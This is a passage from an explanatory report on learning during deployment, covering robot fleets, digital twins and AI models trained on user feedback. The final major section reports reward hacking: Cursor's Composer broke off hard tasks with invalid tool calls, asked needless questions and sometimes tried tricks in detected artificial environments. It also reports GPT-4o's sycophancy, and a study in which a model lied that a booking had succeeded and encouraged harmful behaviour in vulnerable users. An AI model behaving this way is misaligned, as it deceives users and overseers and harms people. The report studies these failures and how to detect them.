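Yu and colleagues prove that this kind of learning raises the expected success rate for a single, sufficiently small update, provided that all the successes come from the current policy. Real fleets also train on successes from older versions of the policy, and they make many updates. The small fleets show that the policy can then get worse, which is a strong reason to test updates before robots use them.

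In the 16-robot test, the 86.7% success rate came from sending out a new policy every 500 training steps. The rate was 80.0% with updates every 1,500 steps and 75.0% with updates every 100 steps. Very frequent updates may leave too little experience from each version, but the best interval probably depends on the method, since Learning While Deploying did well with updates every 50 steps.

The 96-robot run lasted most of a working day and produced 9,834 attempts. Something broke down every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours for each robot. Most faults involved computers or the network, such as a machine running out of memory, and nearly a third involved hardware such as joints or batteries. The system restarted only the affected robots, so the fleet lost just 1.3% of its working time.

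A cloud computer chooses the robot's movements, so a command based on what the robot saw before a breakdown could arrive after the restart, when the scene has changed. To keep the robot from acting on outdated commands, the system labels each command with the process that requested it and discards any from before the restart.

### A robot that retrains itself

A robot can also learn on its own when its body changes. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) built a system that starts and stops learning automatically.

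It uses a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will sense and what reward it will receive over the next 15 steps. The system compares these predictions with what happens:

error = (1/15) × Σ |predicted value − actual value|

It tracks this error for the robot's sensor readings and for its reward. Training starts if either error rises more than three standard deviations above its recent average. For example, if the warehouse robot's predictions of gripping force have been off by an average of 2 newtons recently, with a standard deviation of 0.5, an error above 3.5 newtons would start training.

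The robot keeps working while it learns. The system trains the world model only on new experience, because the robot's body has changed since the older recordings were made. It then trains the policy on the world model's predictions.

Deciding when to stop learning is harder because any one signal can settle too early. The system therefore waits until the reward, the prediction errors and three internal signals have all settled. The internal signals are how well the world model predicts changes, how well the system estimates long-term reward, and how much better the policy's latest actions are than expected. A policy may stop improving, for instance, only because the world model does not yet represent situations the policy still has to learn.

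Most of the tests took place in simulation. When Domberg and Schildbach cut the speed of the motors in one hind leg of a simulated four-legged robot to a third, it tripped and sometimes fell. On average, it walked steadily again after about four minutes of learning. In one failed run, the signals never settled and the system eventually ended the attempt.

The only physical robot was a one-tenth-scale model car on a laboratory track. Its policy came from a simulator, and at first it drove jerkily and crashed. Its driving stabilised after about eight minutes, though it kept learning for roughly another half hour. The researchers then put socks on its rear wheels to make them slip. Reward fell by about 20%, but the average sensor error barely changed, because a large error in predicting the car's rotation was averaged with many accurate predictions. The car learned to drive a little slower.

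The trigger has two weaknesses in a workplace. It can miss slow wear because its baseline is a recent average. It also doesn't distinguish between causes of a failed prediction. A worn joint and a person leaning on the arm would both make the world model's predictions wrong, but only the worn joint calls for more learning. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a robot using reinforcement learning has to make a mistake several times before it learns not to repeat it, which often rules out the method where mistakes are dangerous. They suggest that a damaged inspection robot might learn only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic.

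### Who watches, and where the robots worked

People remained closely involved in both fleets, as the table shows.

| | Learning While Deploying | Collective Experience Learning | Self-adapting model car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Success or failure, plus human interventions | Success or failure, labelled by operators | A formula that rewards speed and penalises collisions |
| Who watches | Operators, who take over when needed | Operators, who monitor safety | Software that tracks errors and reward |
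| Who resets the scene | Not stated | Operators | Not stated |
| Setting | Test fleet of 16 robots | Up to 96 robots at one collection site | Laboratory track |
| Safety results | None reported | None reported | Crashes mentioned but not counted |

Collective Experience Learning removed the need for expert corrections, but each of the fleet's attempts, about 24 a minute, still needed a label and a fresh scene. Software may take over some of this work. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes a research system that automatically resets the scene, runs safety checks and verifies results, while AI coding agents rewrite the program that controls the robots.

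Neither fleet served customers. Both teams use "deployment" to mean running a policy on physical robots. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), AGIBOT's summary of its own work, presents learning from homes, stores and factories as a future step. RECAP came somewhat closer to ordinary use, as Amin and colleagues report that their robots assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory.

Some companies are now bringing this kind of learning to customers. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) reports, based on a media release, that a plastics business uses one start-up's robots to tend 3D printers overnight. Workers show the robots a task, watch them try it and correct them on the spot. The feedback comes from people who have other work to do rather than from operators who only watch the robots.

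Neither fleet study counts collisions, damage or injuries, and Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their method doesn't explicitly address safety. In their final tests, Yu and colleagues treated some mishaps, such as knocking over the vase or poking the table, as failures, but they report only overall success rates.

Counting harm would have taken little extra work, since operators were already labelling the attempts. If they had also recorded collisions and found none in 9,834 attempts, they could have concluded that the average collision rate over the day was very probably below about 3 in 10,000. But that average would have covered many versions of the policy, and the last version, the one worth keeping, would have accounted for only a small part of it.

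## How does a digital twin help a system learn, and when does it mislead?

A digital twin lets a system do some of its trial and error in a computer, where a dropped box does no damage. It can also save a lot of time. If a twin of the warehouse robot ran 25 times faster than real time, and engineers ran 100 copies at once, they could simulate 20 robot-years of work in about three days. But the robot would be learning to do well in the twin, which helps in the warehouse only as far as the twin matches it.

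### What makes a model a twin

Like an ordinary simulator, a digital twin mimics a system and predicts what it will do, but it also needs a two-way link with that system, which the National Academies treat as central. For example, a manufacturer's simulator might represent a typical robot arm with new rubber pads on its gripper, while a twin of robot 12 represents that particular robot, whose pads have worn smooth over 40,000 picks. When robot 12's grip starts to slip, software lowers the twin's estimate of the pads' friction. The twin then predicts how hard the robot needs to squeeze, and the robot's controller adjusts its grip.

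This loop can run in real time, as in controlling a wind farm, or slowly, as when engineers update the twin of an aircraft engine after each flight. A person can also make the final decision. The twin only has to copy the aspects of the system that matter for the decision.

Many models called digital twins lack the link back to the physical system. In *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) distinguish a twin from a "digital shadow", which receives data automatically but sends nothing back automatically. They cite an earlier review in which fewer than 10% of digital twin studies demonstrated the return link.

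### Rehearsing a change

The simplest way to use a twin is to test an action there before the real machine performs it. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (Sun, Van and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of a real robot arm that reaches for a cube while avoiding boxes. A camera locates the objects, and software places them in the twin. The virtual arm then makes one attempt, which takes a second or two, before the physical arm moves. If the virtual arm reaches the cube without a collision, the physical arm receives the same commands. If it fails, an operator demonstrates the task, and the policy trains in the twin until it works again.

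This check is reliable only if the twin represents the table accurately. The conversion from camera image to twin assumes that the camera never moves and that every object rests on the table. If somebody stacked one box on another, the twin could put the upper box at the wrong height and approve a path that the real box blocks.

*TwinLoop* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used rehearsal to help a whole group of learners adapt. It simulated a city in which vehicles generated computing tasks, such as video processing. Each vehicle had its own policy, which ran each task on board or sent it to one of 16 roadside servers, then learned from how long the task took. Conditions changed three times. A rush hour brought more vehicles and heavier tasks, then maintenance slowed half the servers by 50–70%, and finally the servers recovered and the tasks became light.

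After a change, the twin copies the current state of the city, including each vehicle's position, workload and policy. The policies train in the twin for 500 simulated seconds, exploring a lot at first. Because the twin runs about 25 times faster than the city, this takes about 20 seconds. The vehicles then receive the trained policies and keep learning from their real tasks.

The table shows the average time to complete a task, in seconds. The frozen policy is the one that vehicles had learned by the end of a full run without the twin.

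| | Rush hour | Server maintenance | Quiet period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 27.0 | 37.0 | 5.7 |
| Learning without the twin | 18.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| One rehearsal per period | 10.2 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Two rehearsals per period | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.4 |
| Four rehearsals per period | 9.7 | 12.2 | 4.7 |

A single rehearsal cut the average delay in the rush hour by 44%. During maintenance, the average improved only slightly, but the time within which 99% of tasks finished fell from 67 seconds to 30. In the quiet period, rehearsal made performance slightly worse. Four rehearsals did worse than two in every period. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the destabilising effect of very frequent updates.

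However, the "physical" city was also a simulation, running on the same software as the twin. The twin therefore had the right physics, and Zhang and colleagues assumed it could take a complete and accurate snapshot of the city. Their results show how much rehearsal helps when the twin is nearly perfect. In a real city, the benefit would also depend on how well the twin predicted traffic, radio signals and demand.

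### Learning how the physical system behaves

A twin can start with wrong assumptions and correct them from experience. Varetti, Torzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making*, built such a twin for a railway bridge in Sweden, but tested it only on simulated data. As trains cross, the twin uses the bridge's vibrations to estimate its damage. It then chooses whether to do nothing, allow only light trains, make a minor repair or restore the bridge completely.

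To choose well, the twin needs to know how each action tends to change the damage. It learns this by Bayesian updating, which combines a starting estimate with new evidence. In this case the calculation is just counting:

new count = starting count + number of times the result has occurred

For minor repairs, the starting counts are 3 for no improvement, 10 for an improvement of one damage level and 9 for an improvement of two levels. These counts work like a record of 22 imaginary repairs, so the estimated chance of a two-level improvement is 9/22, or 41%. If the next 20 real repairs include 5 one-level and 15 two-level improvements, the counts become 3, 15 and 24, and the estimate rises to 24/42, or 57%. The true figure in the simulated bridge was about 75%, so the twin's starting estimate was too low and the new repairs moved it closer.

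After each update, the twin works out a new maintenance plan for the rest of the bridge's life. Varetti and colleagues compared this learning twin with one that kept its starting counts, using 100 simulated lifetimes of 60 time steps each. The learning twin earned 17% more total reward, which combined revenue, repair costs and penalties for damage. Both twins estimated the damage correctly about 93% of the time, so the gain came from better planning. The bridge never failed under either twin, so the experiment found no difference in safety.

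Counting works well when the true chances stay the same, as they did in this experiment, but it responds slowly when they change. Suppose the warehouse robot's twin has recorded 20 slips in 1,000 lifts, and then the pads wear until 6% of lifts slip. After 100 more lifts with 6 slips, the twin's estimate is 26/1,100, or 2.4%. Counting only the latest 200 lifts would give about 4%, but an estimate from so few lifts varies more by chance. Varetti and colleagues leave methods for forgetting old data to future work.

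### Training the twin and the policy together

In *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification*, Mendez, Schena and colleagues (2026) let the twin and the policy improve each other. Their system is a much simplified wind farm, in which simulated air flows past three devices that extract energy from it. The policy sets how strongly each device works, and its return (total reward) is higher when the devices produce more power and share the work evenly.

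The "physical" system is again a simulation, but this twin, unlike the one in TwinLoop, has a serious flaw. It was deliberately built without the effect that a hard-working device has on the devices downstream, which become less effective. No setting of the twin's six adjustable parameters can reproduce this effect.

The team first ran the system 52 times with varied commands and fitted the twin's parameters to the results. They then searched for the best policy inside the twin and, starting near it, searched for a better one on the system itself for 500 runs. They chose what to try next using a statistical model that combined the twin's prediction for each candidate with a correction learned from measured returns. In one version, they also refitted the twin after runs 150 and 350.

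| Method | Measured return |
|---|---|
| All devices at a constant maximum setting | 39.1 |
| Best policy in the twin, with no further search | 93.7 |
| Search without the twin (better of two versions) | 99.6 |
| Search limited to the region the twin suggests | 95.8 |
| The same, with twin updates | 96.4 |
| Search that can widen beyond that region | 102.3 |
| The same, with twin updates | 101.6 |

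Searches that used the twin took a large early lead. After 50 runs they had reached about 93.7, compared with 77.0 without it. But the searches that had to stay in the twin's suggested region soon stopped improving, and those without a twin overtook them after 250 to 350 runs. The best results came from starting in the suggested region and widening it when measured returns suggested that better results lay outside. This approach still beat searching without the twin when Mendez and colleagues also counted the preparatory runs.

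### How small errors add up

A twin can predict each step well and still be badly wrong about a long task. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, g is the discount and e is the twin's error per step, measured as total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the twin and the real system assign to any event. For example, if a lift can only hold or slip, and the twin puts the chance of a slip at 2.0% when it is really 2.1%, e is 0.001.

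Imagine running the twin and the robot side by side from the same starting point. It is possible to pair their random outcomes so that the two stay together at each step with a probability of at least 1 − e. After t steps, the chance that they have separated is therefore at most t × e. Once they have separated, their rewards at any step can differ by at most 1. The expected difference at step t is therefore also at most t × e. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives a limit on the error in the policy's predicted value:

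error ≤ e × (g + 2g² + 3g³ + …) = g × e / (1 − g)²

With g at 0.99 and e at 0.001, the prediction error is at most 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. The highest possible return is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the prediction could be wrong by up to about 10% of the maximum. With g at 0.9, which gives much less weight to the distant future, the same error per step can make the prediction wrong by at most 0.9% of the maximum.

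This is a worst case, and in practice many errors cancel out, but even a small error can make a twin miss rare accidents. If each pick counts as one step, a twin with an error of 0.001 could predict no collisions while the real robot hits somebody once in every thousand picks. That is a thousand times the one-in-a-million rate that would take so many robot-years to measure. Three days of simulation would therefore measure the twin's collision rate precisely, but the robot's rate could be very different.

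### Why optimisation finds the twin's errors

The limit also assumes that the twin's error stays below e in every situation the policy leads to. Optimising a policy in the twin makes this assumption less likely to hold, because training favours policies with high predicted returns, including those whose returns the twin overestimates.

Suppose the warehouse robot can choose between 20 grips, each with a true value of 100. The twin's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the highest of the 20 predictions will be about 109. With 100 grips to choose from, it will be about 113. The robot still gets only 100, so the wider search makes the prediction for the chosen grip less accurate without improving the result.

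Mendez and colleagues observed something similar. Over 40 rounds of searching inside the twin, the best predicted return rose from 113.7 to 122.8. Most of the early gains were real, as the measured return had also risen substantially by the seventh round. After that, the predicted return kept rising while the measured return stayed flat and then fell slightly. The twin overestimated the final policy's return by 31%, mainly because it did not represent how the devices interfere with each other.

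A digital twin can become much more accurate on average without becoming more useful for choosing the next policy. The choice depends on how the twin ranks the policies, so overrating them all by the same amount would do little harm. Refitting the twin reduced its typical overestimate from 22.5 to 4.3, yet the final policy was slightly worse than without refitting. The twin had become better at telling good policies from bad ones, but not at ranking the best ones. Among the 100 policies with the highest measured returns, the correlation between the twin's ranking and the real one was −0.19 before refitting and −0.15 after.

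### Why data from one policy can mislead

A twin learns only about what the system has done. Mendez and colleagues showed this by fitting their twin to 50 runs in which every device kept a constant setting. Four of the twin's six parameters describe how the flow responds when the settings change, so these runs contained no information about them, and more runs of the same kind would not have helped.

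When tested on constant settings, the resulting twin did about as well as a twin fitted to varied settings. But when the settings varied, its prediction error, measured by the study's loss function, was almost five times as large.

The same could happen in the warehouse. If the robot has always lifted boxes slowly, its recordings contain little about how a box swings when the arm moves fast. The twin might match every slow lift and still badly underestimate the swing in a fast one. A policy trained in this twin could learn to lift fast, because the twin predicts more boxes per hour and no extra drops. Each change to the policy can put the robot in situations that the twin has no data about.

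One remedy is to vary the robot's actions deliberately so that the data cover more situations. In the wind farm study, the twin then represented the response to changing settings much better. It still lacked the missing effect, because no amount of data can make a twin represent something its equations leave out. Varied actions can also be dangerous on a physical robot.

### Twin mismatch as a warning

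Twin mismatch, the difference between what the twin predicts and what the system does, can also help with monitoring. Engineers give the twin the same commands the robot carried out and compare the predicted and measured responses. This can solve part of the problem with a fixed baseline. If the robot starts handling awkward boxes, its drop rate may rise above the old 2%, but a good twin would predict that rise. A mismatch alarm would sound only if the robot dropped more boxes than the twin predicted for that mix of boxes. How large a mismatch should set off the alarm is a statistical question.

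Working out what caused a mismatch is harder. Suppose the twin predicts that the gripper will squeeze a box with a force of 20 newtons, but the sensor reads 16. The table lists four possible causes and a check that could help identify each.

| Possible cause | Useful check | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The force sensor reads too low | A separate gauge shows 20 newtons | Repair the sensor and discard its recent data |
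| The gripper's motor has worn | The separate gauge also shows 16 newtons | Repair the motor, or update the twin and adjust the policy |
| New boxes are softer | The force is normal on a standard test block | Update the twin's description of the boxes |
| The twin leaves something out | The mismatch appears only in certain movements, even after refitting | Change the twin's equations |

These checks need extra equipment or deliberate tests. Chen and colleagues point out that data from normal operation may not be enough to tell a wrong parameter from a wrong model structure, because either can cause the same mismatch.

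A good fit can therefore hide a wrong explanation. In the wind farm study, the true coefficient for how the flow recovers behind a device was 0.5, but fitting the twin to the data gave 0.8. The higher value partly made up for the missing effect. With the true parameter values, the twin's prediction error was almost eight times as large. The fitted value improved the predictions, but an engineer who treated it as a measurement of the flow would have been misled.

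Automatic updates can make this worse. Suppose the force sensor starts reading 20% too low, and the twin adjusts until its predictions match the sensor again. The mismatch disappears, so the alarm stops. But a policy that aims for a reading of 20 newtons now applies a real force of 25 newtons and may start crushing boxes. To avoid this, engineers need to find the likely cause of a large mismatch before they let the twin learn from it.

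### Checking a twin that keeps changing

Engineers check a computer model in three ways. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation tests whether the model represents the real system accurately enough for its intended use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far the predictions could be from the truth and where the errors come from.

If a model stays the same, engineers can do much of the checking before anyone uses it, but a digital twin needs repeated checks. The National Academies note that new sensors may produce different data, and that the physical system may reach states that engineers didn't consider when they first verified the model. The twin's own updates can also introduce errors.

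Chen and colleagues recommend validating a twin during operation, to find out whether it needs an update, and again after each update, before it influences any decision. They report that most existing systems either stop the machine for the second check or skip it and assume that the update helped. They describe a design that avoids both problems by keeping two copies of the model. The live copy keeps supporting decisions while the second copy learns. Software then tests the second copy on new data and switches to it only if it passes.

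It is hard to define what a twin must do to pass a test. Before deployment, engineers can test it across the whole range of conditions they care about. During operation, they have only the data the robot produces, which may cover a narrow range. Chen and colleagues also warn that prediction accuracy may be only weakly related to how well the whole system performs. The wind farm twin, for example, became more accurate, but the policy did not improve. A better test might include checking whether the twin correctly ranks a few policies that engineers have already measured on the real system.

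Estimates of uncertainty can make decisions safer. Suppose a box slips if the gripper squeezes with less than 15 newtons and is crushed above 30. For one setting, the twin predicts 18 newtons, with a 95% chance that the force will lie between 14 and 22. For a slightly firmer setting, the range is 16 to 24. A robot that considered only the best prediction might accept either setting, but the firmer one is safer because the first range includes forces too weak to hold the box.

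The range has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty. Some variation is random, such as small differences between boxes, and remains however much data the twin has. The rest comes from ignorance, such as having no data on a certain type of box, and more data can reduce it. A common way to estimate this second kind is to train several models and see how much they disagree. But models that share a mistake can agree and all be wrong. In the wind farm study, several versions of the twin fitted the constant-setting data almost equally well. Their predicted air speeds differed from one another by at most 3%, but the best-fitting version's predictions differed from the simulated physical system by about 10%.

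Engineers can test the ranges by counting how often the real result falls inside them. If the twin gives a 95% range for the force of each pick, about 950 of 1,000 measured forces should fall within their ranges. Engineers need to repeat this count after each policy update, because ranges that were accurate for slow lifts may be wrong once the robot has learned to lift faster.

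## What goes wrong when systems learn from their users?

Engineers can build a fairly accurate twin of a gripper, but nobody can simulate a person as well. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason for training Cursor's coding assistant on real programmers. They say that the computer the assistant works on is comparatively easy to copy, while a simulated programmer introduces errors. Learning from real users avoids those errors, but the reward then comes from the users' reactions, and a system can get better reactions without doing better work.

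### From reactions to rewards

Cursor began with Tab, its code-completion system, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key, or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, show how this becomes a reward. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion is worth

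0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Nobody programs this threshold into Tab. Its choices are partly random, and training makes the choices that earned more reward more likely. (The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion.)

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit came from interrupting people less often.

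Composer, the assistant that writes and edits larger pieces of code, learns in a similar way, through a five-hour cycle of collecting user reactions, training, testing and release. The tests include Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench. Because the rewards are noisy, each update needs a large batch of them.

Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but a company that can update several times a day may be able to add to them quickly.

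Code can stay in place because nobody has noticed its flaws. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security flaw found a month later does not affect the reward.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Composer did this with its tool calls, the commands it issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by issuing an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

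Suppose success earns 1 and failure costs 1. A task with a 30% chance of success is then worth

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

if Composer attempts it, and 0 if it breaks off. Breaking off is the better choice for any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Training can produce this habit without ever rewarding a broken call. Each failure makes an attempt less likely next time, and because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, the alternatives become more likely.

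Breaking off hard tasks can also raise the recorded success rate. For example, if Composer attempts 100 tasks, half with a 90% chance of success and half with 30%, it completes about 60, for a success rate of 60%. If it breaks off all the hard tasks, it completes only 45, but the system counts just the 50 easy ones, so the recorded rate is 90%.

Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, like any other failure, attempting the task with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 on average, so attempting it is better. In this simple version, though, even a task with a 1% chance of success is worth attempting. To train the model to admit that a task is beyond it, an honest admission would have to score higher than a failure.

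Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits was harder to correct, because some questions are useful. Jackson and colleagues say that, because of a quirk in the reward, asking another question was always safer than making a risky edit, however many questions Composer had already asked. One possible remedy is to subtract a small amount from the reward for each question. If that amount were 0.1, asking would increase the expected reward only when the answer was likely to raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the formula that Cursor adopted instead.

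### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live use but is also less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that hacks its reward just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and object when it doesn't work, so each attempted hack in effect produces a bug report.

Simulated training has its own problems. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that it is in an artificial environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor, and that this led to more reward hacking, which the company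 found with AI monitoring tools.

Meta's experience is a clearer example of users exposing a problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the model to score well with a reward model, a network that predicts which replies people will prefer. It then tested each public version on users for a week.

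A reward model based on user conversations rated replies from version 12 of Meta's character chatbot above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. The figure for successful versions was usually 50–65%. But a second reward model, based on Meta's internal conversations, rated version 12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time. The response from real users was consistent with the second rating. Engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage with the characters, fell by 2.9%, after rising by 18.2% with version 11. Version 12 also used far more emojis than before. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

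In this case users noticed something they didn't like and changed their behaviour. But users can't object to what they don't notice, and Cursor discovered Composer's falling edit rate through its own monitoring. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is true, but reward hacking happens because the reward fails to capture what users want. Even a perfect measure of what users want in the moment would miss harm that they enjoy.

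### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

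Giving predicted user ratings more weight in training can push a model towards flattery. For example, an honest reply might score 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, at 0.76 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70, so training favours it.

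The model did well in automated tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

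GPT-4o stayed frozen between updates rather than learning continuously, and OpenAI had time to test each update, yet the problem reached users. The case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update changed several things at once, including the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Cursor's claim partly holds here, since OpenAI watched user feedback over the weekend and reversed the update within days. But the earlier A/B test had also involved real users, and their reactions helped get the update released. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A person can enjoy each flattering reply and still object, after a few days, to an assistant that always flatters.

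Ratings can also reward pleasantries by accident. Nie and colleagues found that people usually give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "have a good night" are common. A network that learns to predict ratings may then score those phrases highly. People also tended not to rate early clarifying questions, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions, the reverse of Composer's problem. Meta now uses these predictions only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward.

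### Why people reward flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether people like flattery even when it affects their judgement. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Some people used a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and others used a less agreeable one.

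In *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people. People who talked to the flattering version of a model rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship at issue. They also rated the model's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The experiments show that flattery can improve a model's ratings while making people less willing to put things right. They don't show that training on ratings produces flattery, because the researchers set the models' behaviour themselves.

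*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on how much sycophancy comes from feedback. One team found sycophancy in models before any feedback training, but a later test on OpenAI's base models did not reproduce this. A study of 17 models found that training on human preferences amplified sycophancy.

These findings are compatible if feedback strengthens an existing tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring answers. The formula that keeps a robot near its reference policy shows the effect. Suppose a model flatters in 30% of its replies, and flattering replies score 0.2 more than honest ones. With λ at 0.5, training raises the share to 39%. With λ at 0.1, which lets the model move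 further from its starting point, the share rises to 76%. If honest replies scored 0.2 more instead, training with λ at 0.1 would reduce the share to about 5%, so the direction of the change depends on which replies people rate highly.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, because experiments that might train a model to harm people are hard to run on real ones. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that further learning can erode. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the model on the best and worst conversations.

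In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A real traveller would eventually discover the lie, but by then the good rating would already be in the training data.

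In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and some rated the model highly if it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users reacted this way, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If it gave harmful advice to every vulnerable user, a reviewer reading 100 random conversations would find only about two bad ones. An A/B test could show higher satisfaction among both vulnerable users and everyone else.

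The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even until they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but made the model look safer on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

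The experiments show that a learning process can find and exploit a small group of users, but not how often this happens in real products. The model was small, and the researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The same pattern appeared in several Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these are much weaker than current systems.

### Bad feedback on purpose

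Users can also deliberately give misleading feedback. A small group can have a large effect because most people never rate anything. Suppose users ask a chatbot about an obscure politician 10,000 times, and 1% of them rate the reply. If a false answer gets 30 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down, training should make it less likely. But if an organised group adds 50 thumbs-up, most of the ratings (80 out of 150) are favourable. Doing this would be much harder with a common question that attracts thousands of ratings.

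Users may give false feedback for ordinary reasons. If warehouse workers earn a bonus for every box the robot delivers, some may mark crushed boxes as successes, and the robot would learn that squeezing too hard is fine. Williams and colleagues also suggest that people could train a personalised model, even by accident, to behave harmfully only when it recognises their own profile. Tests on other users would not reveal the harmful behaviour.

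Such ratings are hard to spot because honest people often disagree. Nie and colleagues had three people choose the better reply in each of many pairs. Training appeared to raise their reward model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when it was judged against one randomly chosen person's answers. On pairs where all three people agreed, the same training raised it from 66.8% to 71.0%. Asking several people therefore gives a clearer signal, though it costs more. Meta also limits each chat character to 3% of the conversations it selects, to keep popular characters from dominating. This should also make it harder for a group to distort training by flooding one character with messages.

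Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a good example of users manipulating what a chatbot says, but it is weak evidence about learning in deployment. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist messages. People often cite this as an early case of users corrupting a learning system, but some of the messages came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability and did not publish evidence that users' messages had updated Tay's parameters.

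### When the system changes its users

Even when users give honest feedback, the system may influence what they say. Researchers call this performative prediction, which Behdin and colleagues describe as the study of how predictions influence what they predict. For example, a video recommender can create the tastes it predicts. A conversation changed Cheng and colleagues' participants in this way by leaving them surer that they had been right.

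Suppose people who have never used an assistant want praise in 20% of its replies, and then get used to whatever they receive:

preferred share next month = 20% + s × this month's share

The number s measures how strongly the assistant affects users' taste. If s is 0.5 and the company retrains the assistant every month to match current preferences, the share of replies with praise rises from 20% to 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and settles at 40%. If s is 0.8, it keeps rising towards 100%. Each update gives users what they want at the time, so their ratings can stay high throughout.

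To detect this change, the company could keep some users on a frozen version for several months and compare their preferences with everyone else's. A one-week A/B test, like Meta's, would probably be too short.

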